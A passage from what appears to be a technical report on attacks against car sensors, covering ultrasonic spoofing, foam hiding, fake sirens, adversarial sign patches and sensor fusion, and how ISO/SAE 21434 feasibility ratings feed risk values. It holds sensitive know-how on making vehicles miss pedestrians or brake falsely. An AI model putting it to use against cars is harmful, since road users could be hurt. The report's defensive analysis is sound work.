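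They also tried a defence that randomly varies the gap between the sensor's pulses from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The hobby sensor waits 60 milliseconds for an echo, far longer than a car's parking sensor does. The chance that an attack pulse arrives while a sensor is listening is about *W*/*T*, capped at 1, where *W* is the listening time. The last column applies this to a parking sensor that listens for 11.7 milliseconds.

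| Interval between attack pulses | False readings on the hobby sensor | Standard deviation of the false distance | Expected false readings on a parking sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 29% | 270 cm | 6% |
| 100 ms | 52% | 307 cm | 12% |
| 50 ms | 100% | 246 cm | 23% |
| 10 ms | 100% | 49 cm | 100% |

Random timing should therefore protect a car better than it protected the hobby sensor, except against very rapid pulses. Those still produce a close phantom, though its distance jumps about. Software that looks for these jumps detected 95 to 97 per cent of attacks in the tests. But with the setting for 100-millisecond attacks, it also raised a false alarm on 3.3 per cent of normal readings. At five readings a second, that is one false alarm about every six seconds, too often for a car to stop each time.

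### A constant tone that moves the obstacle

*Spoofing Attack on Ultrasonic Distance Sensors Using a Continuous Signal* (Gluck, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that requires no timing. The researchers found that a constant tone causes a brief spike in the sensor's amplifier, which the sensor mistakes for an echo. A stronger tone makes the spike come earlier, so the obstacle appears closer. The attacker controls the apparent distance by changing the tone's volume or frequency.

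The attack worked on 10 of 11 sensor models, though on some it was inconsistent or worked only over a narrow range of frequencies. Settings the team found on one sensor also worked on eight others of the same model. The attack also worked on a commercial drone, which climbed when the tone made the ground seem closer. The team did not test a car, and a sensor that adapts its threshold to noise may just stop detecting objects, as the cars' sensors did in 2016.

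The parts for one transmitter cost a dollar or two, but attacking from farther away takes more transmitters. Sound spreads out, so an attack from *D* times the distance takes *D*² times the power. One transmitter reached the drone from about 3 metres, and nine together reached it from 9 metres. By the same rule, 30 metres would take a hundred transmitters.

### Foam, tape and wiring

Soft material may be enough to hide an object from an ultrasonic sensor. Yan and colleagues report that damping foam absorbed most of the echo and easily hid an obstacle or a person. In *Autonomous Vehicle Ultrasonic Sensor Vulnerability and Impact Assessment*, Lim, Keoh and Thing (2018) wrapped a drink can in acoustic foam and put it 30 centimetres from a hobby sensor, which detected nothing in range. Sticky tape over the sensor's transmitter or receiver had the same effect.

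They also placed two such sensors face to face, 30 centimetres apart, and one reported an obstacle at 14 to 17 centimetres. This was probably because each sensor picked up the other's pulse after a one-way trip and halved the distance as if the sound had gone there and back. Two cars reversing towards each other could disturb their sensors in the same way without any attacker.

Results with foam on hobby sensors may not carry over to cars. Lou and colleagues found that a blanket 20 centimetres away absorbed the pulses of two sensors but not those of a third, which was weatherproof. Gahm, Haller and Kriesten (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors*, tested an automotive system in the laboratory and found that physical changes to the surroundings made the signal much worse, but the system still detected objects.

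Attacks on the wiring between the sensors and the control unit were more effective. With moderate effort, the team falsified measurements in a controlled way or made them disappear. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) notes that most studies had looked at signals sent through the air instead. Gahm and colleagues carried out a TARA, then tested its attack paths. The tests largely confirmed the risk ratings but led them to refine some of the feasibility scores.

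### Low speed, short range and limited harm

Sound travels slowly, which makes the attack easier to time, but the sensor's short range leaves little opportunity. A car reversing at 5 km/h covers the sensor's 2-metre range in 1.4 seconds, sending about 14 pulses. The attacker needs a device in the right parking space when a car uses that space. Lim and colleagues point out that parking assistance works only at very low speed, and *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes jamming and spoofing of ultrasonic sensors as applicable only to slowly moving vehicles.

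Low speed also limits the damage. A car at 5 km/h has less than a hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h, so most collisions will do little more than dent a bumper. But even a slow car can run over a person behind it, especially if nobody is at the wheel. An analyst who rates the impact as minor because the car is only parking would miss this case.

Manufacturers may come to rely on ultrasonic sensors for more than measuring distance. Nesti, Boddana and Yaman (2023) work on recognising objects from ultrasonic signals in *Ultra-Sonic Sensor based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, and say the problem has had very little attention. If a car recognised objects this way, attackers could also target it with signals computed to mislead its recognition system, like those that mislead camera networks.

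### How a car detects a siren

A microphone can pick up an ambulance that is still behind a corner, where no camera or LiDAR can detect it. *Real-Time Acoustic Perception for Automotive Applications* (Yin, Damiano and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which software turns the recording into a picture of its frequencies over time and a neural network classifies the picture. Traffic, rain and wind interfere with the recording, sirens differ between countries, and few places on a car protect a microphone from vibration and weather.

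Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, built a siren detection system for Baidu's Apollo. They put two microphone units, each costing less than $100, at the rear of the roof as a compromise between sound quality and wind noise. The software keeps frequencies from 500 to 1,800 hertz, analyses half a second of sound at a time and estimates the siren's direction and distance.

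At distances of 10 to 50 metres, the system detected 99.16 per cent of sirens. The median error was 9.6 degrees for direction and 9.3 metres for distance. Between 90 and 100 metres, it detected 95 per cent. The best model classified 94.4 per cent of all recordings correctly. If it detected at least 95 per cent of the sirens at every distance, it must have reported a siren in more than 5 per cent of the recordings that had none. Newer systems may do better.

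### Replayed sirens and masking noise

None of this work on siren detection includes an attack, so a feasibility rating has to be based on how the detectors work, basic acoustics and attacks against other audio software. The best evidence on replayed sirens comes from how Sun and colleagues collected their training data. They could not follow real ambulances and measure their positions, so they mounted a siren device on an ordinary test car. The network therefore learned to accept the kind of sound an attacker would produce with a siren on a car.

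A recording played through a loudspeaker should work nearly as well, since ordinary loudspeakers reproduce the frequencies that the software keeps. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance, so a loudspeaker 5 metres from the car needs only a hundredth of the power of a real siren 50 metres away to be as loud at the car. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and doesn't have to alter anything in the road scene. People nearby will hear the siren too, but in a city they may not find it unusual.

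To defend against false sirens, a car could wait until a camera detects an emergency vehicle, but this gives up the main advantage of having microphones. It could instead slow down at the sound and pull over only once a camera confirms the vehicle. A false siren would then cause a delay and perhaps a rear-end collision, but not a sudden swerve.

Hiding a real siren is harder. Yin and colleagues created 15,000 training clips in which the background noise had between 1 and 1,000 times the power of the siren or horn. For noise to reach the car with 1,000 times the power of a siren 50 metres away, a loudspeaker 5 metres from the car would need to emit ten times the siren's power. If the siren were 10 metres away, the loudspeaker would need 250 times its power. Much weaker noise may be enough, because training on such clips does not prove that a detector copes with them. Even then, the attacker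 has to be beside the target car when an emergency vehicle approaches.

### Computed audio

*SirenAttack* has nothing to do with emergency vehicles, despite its name. Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) used it against software that recognises spoken commands, speakers and sound events such as breaking glass. The attack adds a faint computed noise *δ* to a recording *x* so that a classifier *f* gives the answer *t* that the attacker wants:

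*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

People can hardly tell the altered recording from the original. In one test, 99.45 per cent of attempts succeeded. The attacker needs either the model's internals or the confidence scores it returns for each query, and is unlikely to get either from a production car.

The method also assumes that the attacker has the recording and can compute a noise to fit it. Beside a road, the attacker can only add sound to what already reaches the microphones, including a siren whose exact waveform nobody knows in advance. The added sound must still work despite distance, echoes, wind and engine noise, and it reaches each microphone at a slightly different time. The filter in the Baidu system would also remove any part of the added sound outside 500 to 1,800 hertz.

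Attackers may be able to overcome these obstacles. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that hid voice commands in songs, which speech recognition software detected when the songs were played over the air. They also cite DolphinAttack, which sends commands on ultrasound that people cannot hear but a microphone converts into ordinary signals. This method might deliver a siren that only the car's microphones detect, though a microphone that suppresses ultrasound would prevent it.

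The attacks on both kinds of sensor could score as follows under Annex G's point system. The last row is for an attacker who has to develop the method and extract the car's network, while the other rows are for attacks that use known methods.

| Attack | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam on an obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
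| Jamming a car that parks itself | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High |
| Phantom obstacle at a chosen distance | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Replayed siren | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Noise that masks a real siren | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 18 | Medium |
| Computed audio against a siren detector | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31 | Very low |

The foam attack and the siren replay have the same score, but both ratings are uncertain. Yan and colleagues easily hid obstacles with foam, but the system that Gahm and colleagues tested still detected objects after physical changes to its surroundings. The rating for the replay is based on the siren detector's training data. A manufacturer could test the first attack with a sheet of foam and the second with a loudspeaker, either one in an afternoon.

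Computed audio scores 31 points, the same as a patch optimised against one production car. As with the patch, a published method that transferred from a public model would reduce the total to 11. Even then, an attacker who only wants the car to pull over would have little reason to use computed audio, because a recorded siren has the same effect. Computed audio would be worth the effort mainly for someone who wants bystanders to notice nothing, or who wants to hide a real siren without drowning it out.

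## Replications, whole-vehicle tests and incident records

Most of the success rates above come from the people who invented the attacks. An analyst who uses these rates in a threat analysis assumes that others could repeat the attacks and that they would work on different cars. Replications and tests on production cars generally show lower success rates than the original experiments, but a few attacks work reliably on production cars.

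### Repeating a published sign attack

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) split feasibility into applicability and reproducibility. Reproducibility is how easily someone can get an attack to work from its published description or code. The two researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, took the position of a security analyst who knows AI and cybersecurity but has limited time.

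They chose GRAPHITE, a method for computing patches for road signs, because they considered it the most advanced one with adequate documentation and code. They tested the white-box version, which starts with a pattern covering the whole picture and adjusts it until the network gives the wrong answer on at least 80 of 100 varied copies. It then repeatedly cuts away the areas that contribute least and recomputes the pattern until the attack fails, and uses the last pattern that worked as the patch.

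The published paper omits some settings, so Hamon and Junklewitz had to look them up in the code, where they also had to fix several faults. They then wrote their own version and ran it on ten types of German road sign. The table gives the average robustness, the share of varied pictures on which a patch still fools the network.

| Test | Average robustness |
|---|---|
| Original program | 77.53% |
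| New version, same kinds of variation | 75.37% |
| New version, no variation | 68.44% |
| New version, different kinds of variation | 54.97% |

The attack is fairly reproducible under its inventors' conditions, since the new version came within about two percentage points of the published result. The later drop is most fairly measured from 75.37 to 54.97 per cent, because both figures come from the same program. Hamon and Junklewitz suspect that the patches fit the variations used to compute them, which would also explain the strange result that they worked less well on unvaried pictures.

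To test applicability, the researchers simulated errors in printing and placing the patch as well as changes in what the camera records.

| Simulated change | Average robustness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Darker picture | 0.54 |
| Brighter picture | 0.35 |
| Different perspective | 0.23 |
| Five changes together, four combinations | 0.07 to 0.18 |

The five changes were a 5-degree rotation of the patch, a colour shift, and changes in brightness, saturation and perspective. Perspective and brightness account for most of the fall to 0.07. The perspective change alone leaves about a third of the original robustness and brightening alone leaves half, so together they would leave about 0.12 if they acted independently.

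These averages may understate the attack's strength. The standard deviation at the starting value of 0.70 was 0.34, and most of the variation came from the choice of sign and wrong answer, so an attacker who doesn't mind which mistake the car makes can pick an easy pair.

Hamon and Junklewitz printed patches on A4 paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Lighting made little difference, but a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked. They could not consistently produce robust patches, and concluded that doing so on a road would take significant resources and knowledge.

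### How far one replication goes

By contrast, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) writes in *Automated driving as an AI application area* that an attacker can "easily generate" a disturbance that turns a stop sign into a 100 km/h limit. The two accounts are compatible if BSI means altering a digital picture, because printing the pattern, placing it accurately and photographing it from a moving car are separate problems.

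Hamon and Junklewitz tested one attack on one simple network and gave no success rate for the laboratory test, so their results do not show that patches fail in general. The newer posters by Ma and colleagues worked outdoors over a range of distances. The replication does support including points for expertise in the rating, at least for the first person who tries to turn a research paper into a working patch.

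Hamon and Junklewitz published their code, so a later attacker can skip much of the programming. Under Breier and Hou's rule, which assumes an attacker who repeats a known method, that work should earn few points. The attack is still sensitive to angle and distance, but Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 has no factor for this. A patch with a robustness of 0.07 gets the same total as one with 0.70, unless the analyst adds time for finding a place where it works.

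Before using a published success rate, an analyst should also check whether the attack's assumptions fit the vehicle function. If the function takes speed limits from a map as well as from the camera, an altered sign may have no effect. In their review, Zhang and colleagues list the absence of map data as a condition for sign attacks. The analyst can then check whether the attacker could get the access to the network that the attack needs, and whether the car's camera resembles the one in the experiment. If the attack still looks possible, the next step is to run it on the function itself, first with altered images and then with a printed version.

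### Sign recognition in production cars

The largest test of this kind is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the study behind the UC Irvine announcement. The researchers tried published attacks on four production cars in 30 combinations, 28 of which failed. The average success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Because 6.67 per cent is two out of 30, the two combinations that worked must have done so every time.

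The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) and made three runs per combination. Three runs are weak evidence about a single attack, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. But if all 30 combinations had worked half the time, only about four would have failed in every run, so bad luck cannot explain why 28 did.

One likely cause is that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they detect it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection in every frame until the car has passed, whereas a false sign only has to be detected once.

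Test speed also matters when a car remembers signs it has detected, because an attack must then hide the sign in every frame. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and can read a sign during the last 20 metres. At 8 km/h it takes about 270 frames, and an attack with an independent 99 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each frame succeeds in only 7 per cent of approaches. At 50 km/h it takes 43 frames, and the attack succeeds in 65 per cent of approaches. Real frames are not independent, so the true difference is probably smaller, but tests at walking pace may well underestimate how often attacks hide signs from faster cars.

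In the earlier worked example, a patch computed on a public network scored 11 points, or high feasibility, provided that it also fooled the car. Most of the patterns in this study did not fool the car, so an analyst should test older patterns of this kind before assuming that they transfer. The study does not show how well an attacker would do with the car's own network, the case that scored 31.

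False signs, such as the newer posters by Ma and colleagues, may be more promising for attackers because a single detection can be enough. A manufacturer could also use one of the few models on which an attack works every time.

### Distance errors in openpilot

The code of the driver-assistance software openpilot is public, so researchers can examine errors inside the system. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the openpilot neural network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They altered the part of each video frame that showed this vehicle and compared the network's estimates with those for the original video. The table gives the average errors in metres.

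| Change to the picture | Vehicle within 20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One-step computed pattern | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| Pattern that adapts from frame to frame | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Pattern refined over many steps | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |

The network tolerated random noise but not computed patterns. The errors were largest at close range, probably because a nearby vehicle fills more of the image and leaves more room for the pattern. An average error of 34 metres is greater than the distance to any vehicle within 20 metres.

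Chen and colleagues changed the pixels directly, so these numbers do not apply to a sticker on the back of a lorry. The strongest attacks also use the network's internals. To do the same in traffic, an attacker would need access to the camera data inside the car, which changes the points for knowledge and window of opportunity. The experiment also used recorded video. In a moving car, a wrong distance estimate would change the braking, and therefore the gap to the vehicle ahead and the next image. The driver might also step in.

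The same attacks ranked differently when Chen and colleagues used them to alter pictures of stop signs for YOLOv8, a public detector that is not part of openpilot. The pattern refined over many steps left the detector's accuracy score at 95 per cent, while random noise cut it to 70 per cent. An attack that is strong against one camera-based function may be weak against another.

Defences also had uneven effects. Randomly resizing and shifting the image cut the largest close-range error from 34.45 to 5.04 metres. But for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away, it moved the estimates by more than 20 metres in the opposite direction, even when the attack was only random noise. A manufacturer that used this defence to justify a lower feasibility rating would have to accept these new errors at longer range.

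### How an error reaches the brakes

A wrong distance or a false object has to pass through several more stages before the car brakes. Zhang and colleagues represent these stages in an error propagation graph, whose nodes are attacks, component errors, and physical consequences such as collisions. One node leads to the next only under stated conditions, which depend on how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many frames it lasts, how far it exceeds ordinary faults, whether it changes over time, and how close to the car it takes effect.

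Zhang and colleagues use the graph to trace how a moving LiDAR phantom at medium range can cause hard braking, so that the attacker does not have to create one directly in front of the car. Suppose the attack works in 80 per cent of frames:

1. Because this is below 90 per cent, Zhang and colleagues rate the error's continuity as medium at most. That is enough for the tracking software to accept the false vehicle.
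2. Tracking fills the gaps between detections, which raises continuity to high.
3. Prediction needs high continuity and an object that moves. It extends the false vehicle's path into the car's own path.
4. The planner now has a conflict at close range and brakes hard.

Tracking fills in the frames in which the attack fails to produce a moving phantom, so a success rate of 80 per cent per frame may cause the same braking as one of 95 per cent. A stationary phantom at the same distance may have no effect even if it appears in every frame, because the prediction stage has no movement to extrapolate.

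Tracking makes it harder to hide an object because it tolerates an occasional missed detection, so the object has to stay undetected for longer. Some attacks target tracking directly by making the detector report an object slightly out of place for a few frames in a row. The tracker can then follow the false movement and lose the real object. Attacks on prediction are harder to sustain, and Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading the software for six frames was much harder than misleading it for one.

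Errors can also start late in the processing chain. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical test in which researchers placed objects around a parked car. The objects disturbed the LiDAR detection, the software predicted that the parked car would move, and the victim vehicle braked hard to give way. In other work, carefully placed objects made the planner brake or take a detour. Perception may detect such objects correctly, in which case a better detector would not help. This kind of environment modification takes hardly any technical effort, although finding a suitable place may take some.

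The graph helps check whether an attack is missing a step, but it does not give probabilities. It is based on expert judgement. Two experts drew each attack's graph separately and then settled their differences, and 15 other researchers gave feedback. The graph also assumes separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Openpilot's network detects lanes and vehicles and also plans the driving, so an analyst could not assign an error to one stage as easily.

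### Two sensors and the rule that joins them

Sensor fusion can stop an error before it reaches tracking. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, but researchers had tested only four of them against fusion. The success rates of the other 55 may not apply to a car that combines sensors.

Fusion does not make every attack harder. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately and the system then matches the results. Khan and colleagues describe a common way of doing this. The system projects the LiDAR's box onto the camera image and calculates the overlap

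*o* = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

If *o* exceeds a threshold, the two boxes count as the same object. The designers must also decide what happens when only one sensor detects an object. Suppose one attack fools the camera 60 per cent of the time and another fools the LiDAR 30 per cent of the time, whether the aim is to hide an object or create one. If the two outcomes are independent, the attacker's chances of success are as follows.

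| Rule | Hide, camera attack only | Create, camera attack only | Hide, both attacks | Create, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 0% | 60% | 18% | 72% |
| Both sensors must agree | 60% | 0% | 72% | 18% |

A car that brakes when either of two sensors detects an object is hard to blind but easy to stop with a false object. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false objects harder to create but real ones easier to hide, because the attacker only has to fool one sensor. Real systems combine the sensors in more complicated ways, but the trade-off remains. An analyst who lowers a rating because of sensor fusion should therefore say whether the lower rating applies to hidden objects, false objects or both.

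### Objects and signals that fool several sensors

The sensors in the table are not independent if one object can fool several of them at once. Zhang and colleagues list three studies of physical objects that go undetected by both cameras and LiDAR. Attackers compute the object's shape so that its camera image and its laser echoes both mislead the networks that process them. Khan and colleagues cite objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time and can get past checks that rely on redundancy.

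Other attacks manipulate only the LiDAR but place the false points where they match the camera image. A camera determines an object's direction but not its distance, so the box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that widens with distance. False LiDAR points inside this region match the image of the real car, even if they are much nearer or farther away than the car. Fusion software may accept them because both sensors seem to detect the same car.

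Sensor fusion probably adds more work for attackers who inject signals than for those who modify the environment. An attacker using light against both a camera and a LiDAR may need two devices that affect the same apparent object at the same time. A single computer-designed object can attack both sensors without synchronisation or an operator present, though designing it takes considerable effort.

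This difference has little effect on the Annex G score. Needing multiple experts instead of one adds 2 points, and needing multiple bespoke devices instead of one adds another 2. The total rises further only if the combined attack also takes longer to develop or has a narrower window of opportunity. For a later attacker with a published method, fusion may add as little as 4 points, which is less than the width of the medium band.

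### Camera and radar in the same model

Cars often combine cameras with radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five open-source fusion models in October 2026. Two detect objects and three estimate distances. The team attacked one sensor at a time by altering recorded data from nuScenes. The table shows the effect of the strongest setting for five of the 11 attacks.

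| Attack | Change in detection score | Change in average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur in the camera image | −25% | +116 to +412% |
| Extra lens in front of the camera | −23 to −26% | +71 to +280% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | −4 to −8% | +13 to +21% |
| 70% of radar points removed | −3% | +2 to +4% |
| False radar points added, 50% of the original number | −2 to −7% | +1 to +2% |

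Attacks on the camera did far more damage than attacks on the radar, and the damage varied widely between models. In one model, even the weakest vertical blur increased the distance error by 251 per cent, a result that Zhou and colleagues stress. In the other two, the error rose by 37 to 104 per cent.

The detection scores may understate the attacks' effect in front of the car. Vehicles in the nuScenes dataset have six cameras, and the team altered only the front camera's images. Several strong camera attacks reduced both detectors' scores by no more than about a quarter. The detectors may have lost most objects ahead while still detecting those to the sides and rear. If so, the radar gave little help in front, where the car needed it most.

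Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the models use radar. Camera images contain much more detail, and the object detectors commonly start with the objects the camera has found, then add the radar points that match. Unmatched points have little influence, so a phantom that appears only on radar tends to disappear. But an object the camera has missed may stay undetected, even if the radar measured it correctly.

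For such models, fusion justifies a lower feasibility rating for creating a phantom through radar alone, but gives little reason to lower the rating for an attack on the camera. A car with a separate radar-based emergency braking system could behave quite differently, and the study did not test one.

The comparison is also a limited measure of feasibility. Blurring a whole image is easy on a computer, but doing it with sound requires a stabilised camera and a nearby loudspeaker. Someone also has to fit the extra lens to the vehicle. The radar attacks were measured by the number of altered points, not by whether those points formed a convincing car in the lane ahead. One well-placed phantom could be dangerous without noticeably changing an average over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues did not attack both sensors together.

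### The incident record

The BSI evaluated 107 reports of automotive vulnerabilities and incidents between February 2024 and March 2025, according to heise online's *BSI* (2025). Of the 59 reports that it classified by origin, 46 (78 per cent) came from security analyses or research in which somebody had built a proof of concept. It did not classify the other 48, so those 46 make up only 43 per cent of all the reports.

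Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), which carries the agency's statement, adds that criminal exploitation of the reported vulnerabilities was "rather rare". Most of the vulnerabilities required an attacker to have physical access to a component or be near the vehicle, for example to attack it over Bluetooth. Eighteen could be exploited over the internet.

These figures cover all kinds of automotive IT, including entertainment systems, web portals and a leak of customers' location data. The BSI mentions manipulated inputs to sensors and AI components as a new risk, but gives no separate count for them. The figures therefore do not show that researchers carried out 78 per cent of attacks on perception, or that criminals carried out the rest.

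Newer reports do not fill the gap. BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) describes the general state of IT security in Germany as "tense to critical". That is worse than before, but the assessment is not specific to cars. In October 2026, *Rollende Sicherheitslücken* (2026), a German news item whose title means "rolling security holes", reported research from Gothenburg showing that the number of known flaws in vehicle software has fallen since 2019, though their nature has changed. Such a count may leave out a poster that fools several makes of car, even if it causes accidents, because the poster, unlike most software flaws, has no single affected product and no repair.

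Crash statistics include accidents of every kind. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety agency NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but the total does not show whether anyone had interfered with a sensor.

### Feasibility, motive or poor detection

The small number of known attacks could mean that they are hard to carry out, that few people want to, or that nobody recognises them. Suppose people attempt *n* attacks, a share *s* succeeds, and investigators recognise and report a share *d* of the successes. The expected number of known attacks is

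*K* = *nsd*

If attacks occur independently and nobody has reported any, the expected number of reports is probably below 3, because an expected number of 3 would leave only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. The number of successful attacks is then probably below 3/*d*, where *d* is the fraction that investigators recognise. This limit is 3 if they recognise every success and 300 if they recognise one in a hundred. Without an estimate of *d*, an empty record is weak evidence of low feasibility.

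Tracking fast cars with roadside lasers is difficult, which is a good explanation for the absence of such attacks. Difficulty cannot explain the absence of crude attacks, since a man in Arizona stopped robotaxis with a T-shirt. He did it deliberately and the case became public, but it was a stunt rather than a crime.

Low motive is more plausible for crude attacks. Hamon and Junklewitz point out that an attacker might get a similar effect by altering a sign at random, and that nobody has good evidence on what would motivate attacks on road signs. Someone who wants to cause accidents can also remove a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. A computed patch mainly helps someone who wants to affect automated cars without alerting the people around them. Low motive today does not justify a low rating for a vehicle's whole life, because automated cars will become more common targets as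 they spread and because motive is not one of Annex G's feasibility factors.

Some attacks are easier to detect than others. Andy Weedman's Tesla braked repeatedly at the same place, which led him to the billboard that was causing it to stop. After a single sudden stop, most drivers would probably assume an ordinary software fault, and an infrared lamp or a loudspeaker may be gone before anyone looks for it.

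Manufacturers could estimate *d* better by saving the raw sensor data whenever a car brakes hard for an object that then vanishes. The saved camera images would show a poster or an infrared pattern, and the LiDAR data would show the cloud of random points left by flooding. Manufacturers could also stage known attacks on test cars and count how many their investigators identify from the recordings.

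## How feasibility ratings enter safety assessment

Manufacturers know of too few real attacks on perception to plan defences from accident records, so they rely on feasibility ratings. For example, a manufacturer's analysts have to work out how somebody could cause a car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) to miss a pedestrian by interfering with its sensors. They then give each possibility a risk value and decide which ones need a defence.

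### Finding the attack scenarios

*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) lists what could go wrong in a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) that uses radar, cameras and LiDAR. It uses STPA, a safety analysis method for finding accidents that can happen even when no component has failed.

They began with five safety constraints. One requires the car to brake within a set time once the nearest object ahead is within a set distance. They then found 21 control actions that could violate the constraints, such as braking too late or not at all, and derived 15 hazard scenarios from those actions. They sorted published sensor attacks into 11 types by effect and matched these to the hazards, which produced 102 attack scenarios. For example, a patch stops the camera from detecting a pedestrian, or jamming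 stops the radar from doing so.

The team simulated the jamming scenario with a car travelling at 25 km/h and a pedestrian stepping out from behind stationary vehicles. Using radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only when it had almost reached them, and it crashed, but with a camera as well it stopped in time. Tracking software that accepted an object after two detections in a row led to fewer crashes than software that waited for nine detections out of twelve, but it sometimes made the car brake too early.

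The camera could help only because nobody was attacking it. The list also contains no feasibility ratings, so an attack that requires a poster counts the same as one that requires a laboratory until an analyst rates them.

### From feasibility to a risk value

ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example matrix that combines feasibility with impact. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) reproduces it:

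| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pedestrian's death is a severe impact, so only the top row applies here. In that row, each step in feasibility changes the risk value by one.

The next table applies the matrix to a patch that hides a pedestrian from the camera. The attacker has to get the pattern onto people, perhaps by handing out printed bags. The totals use Annex G's points and are illustrative.

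| What the analysts assume | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch from a public model works on the car, and anyone may carry it | 11 | High | 5 |
| The same patch works, but people must carry it for days before a suitable car passes | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| The same patch works, but one particular person must carry it | 20 | Low | 3 |
| The patch works only if the attacker computes it on the car's own network | 31 | Very low | 2 |

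The car is the same in every row, but its risk value depends on whom the attacker wants to harm and whether the patch transfers. The A4 sheet that hid a pedestrian from a slow car is only weak evidence for the top row, so the manufacturer would have to test its own car before choosing between risk values of 5 and 2.

### Treatment, requirement and evidence

According to Unger and colleagues, the standard gives a company four ways to treat a risk: avoid it by removing its source, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it if impact and feasibility are low. Avoiding this risk would mean removing AEB, which would leave pedestrians worse off. Insurance would pay for the harm without preventing it. The manufacturer therefore has to reduce the risk or accept it, and a risk value of 4 or 5 is hard to accept when someone could die.

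To reduce the risk, the manufacturer needs a requirement that engineers can test, such as "At up to 40 km/h, the car brakes for a person-sized object in its path if the radar detects it, even if the camera does not classify it as a person." This makes the patch much less useful, but it lets the radar alone trigger the brakes, so a radar phantom may now stop the car. The analysts have to assess the risk of false braking before they adopt the requirement.

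Ordinary AEB tests provide little evidence that the car meets such a requirement. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the tests use standardised dummies on moving platforms, and that a manufacturer could tune a system to these dummies without making it reliable for people in different clothing. The dummies also carry no adversarial patterns.

The manufacturer would have to put printed patches on a dummy and drive towards it repeatedly. If the patch hides the dummy in a share *p* of approaches, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent approaches is

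(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The testers need 59 approaches without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 5 per cent. The result applies only to the patches, lighting and software version they tested.

Breier and Hou offer a useful rule for rating countermeasures before such results exist. They distinguish documented evidence, such as a summary of a supplier's evaluation, from demonstrated evidence, meaning test results that the analysts can review, from production-like hardware and software. A mere description of the countermeasure earns no credit in the rating. They require demonstrated evidence when the impact is major or severe and the attack reaches beyond a single unit. Their scheme covers attacks on chips, but an adversarial patch that works on every car with the same network would meet both conditions. Under this rule, the patch would keep its risk value of 5 until the manufacturer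 had tested the defence.

### Assurance levels and targeted feasibility

The risk value helps a company decide whether to act. A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), from CAL1 to CAL4, determines how rigorously its engineers design, review and test. Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 gives an example scheme for deriving the level from impact and attack vector. According to Breier and Hou, a physical vector leads to CAL2 for severe impact and CAL1 for major or moderate impact, the lowest level any vector gets for each impact rating.

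If analysts classify a sticker as a physical attack, the missed pedestrian gets CAL2. If they classify it as adjacent, the level is higher. The choice changes the amount of testing, although the attack and the harm stay the same. For attacks that modify the environment, a company should therefore set the level by impact and by how many cars the object can affect.

Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is the feasibility rating that an attack should have once the defences are in place. The term comes from ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a specification that was still being published in October 2026. A company that accepts risk values up to 3 would set a target of "low or below" for the missed pedestrian, which means at least 20 points.

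The patch from a public model scores 11, so the defences have to add 9 points. If the attacker must also fool the radar, the attack might take several experts instead of one (2 more points) and specialised equipment to build a shaped object (4 more). The total would then be 17, which is medium and misses the target. Retraining the network so that public patches stop working would return the score to 31, but only until somebody finds a new pattern that transfers.

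### The same missed pedestrian in HARA

Functional safety engineers assess the missed pedestrian separately, in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262. They assume that a malfunction happens and rate three things:

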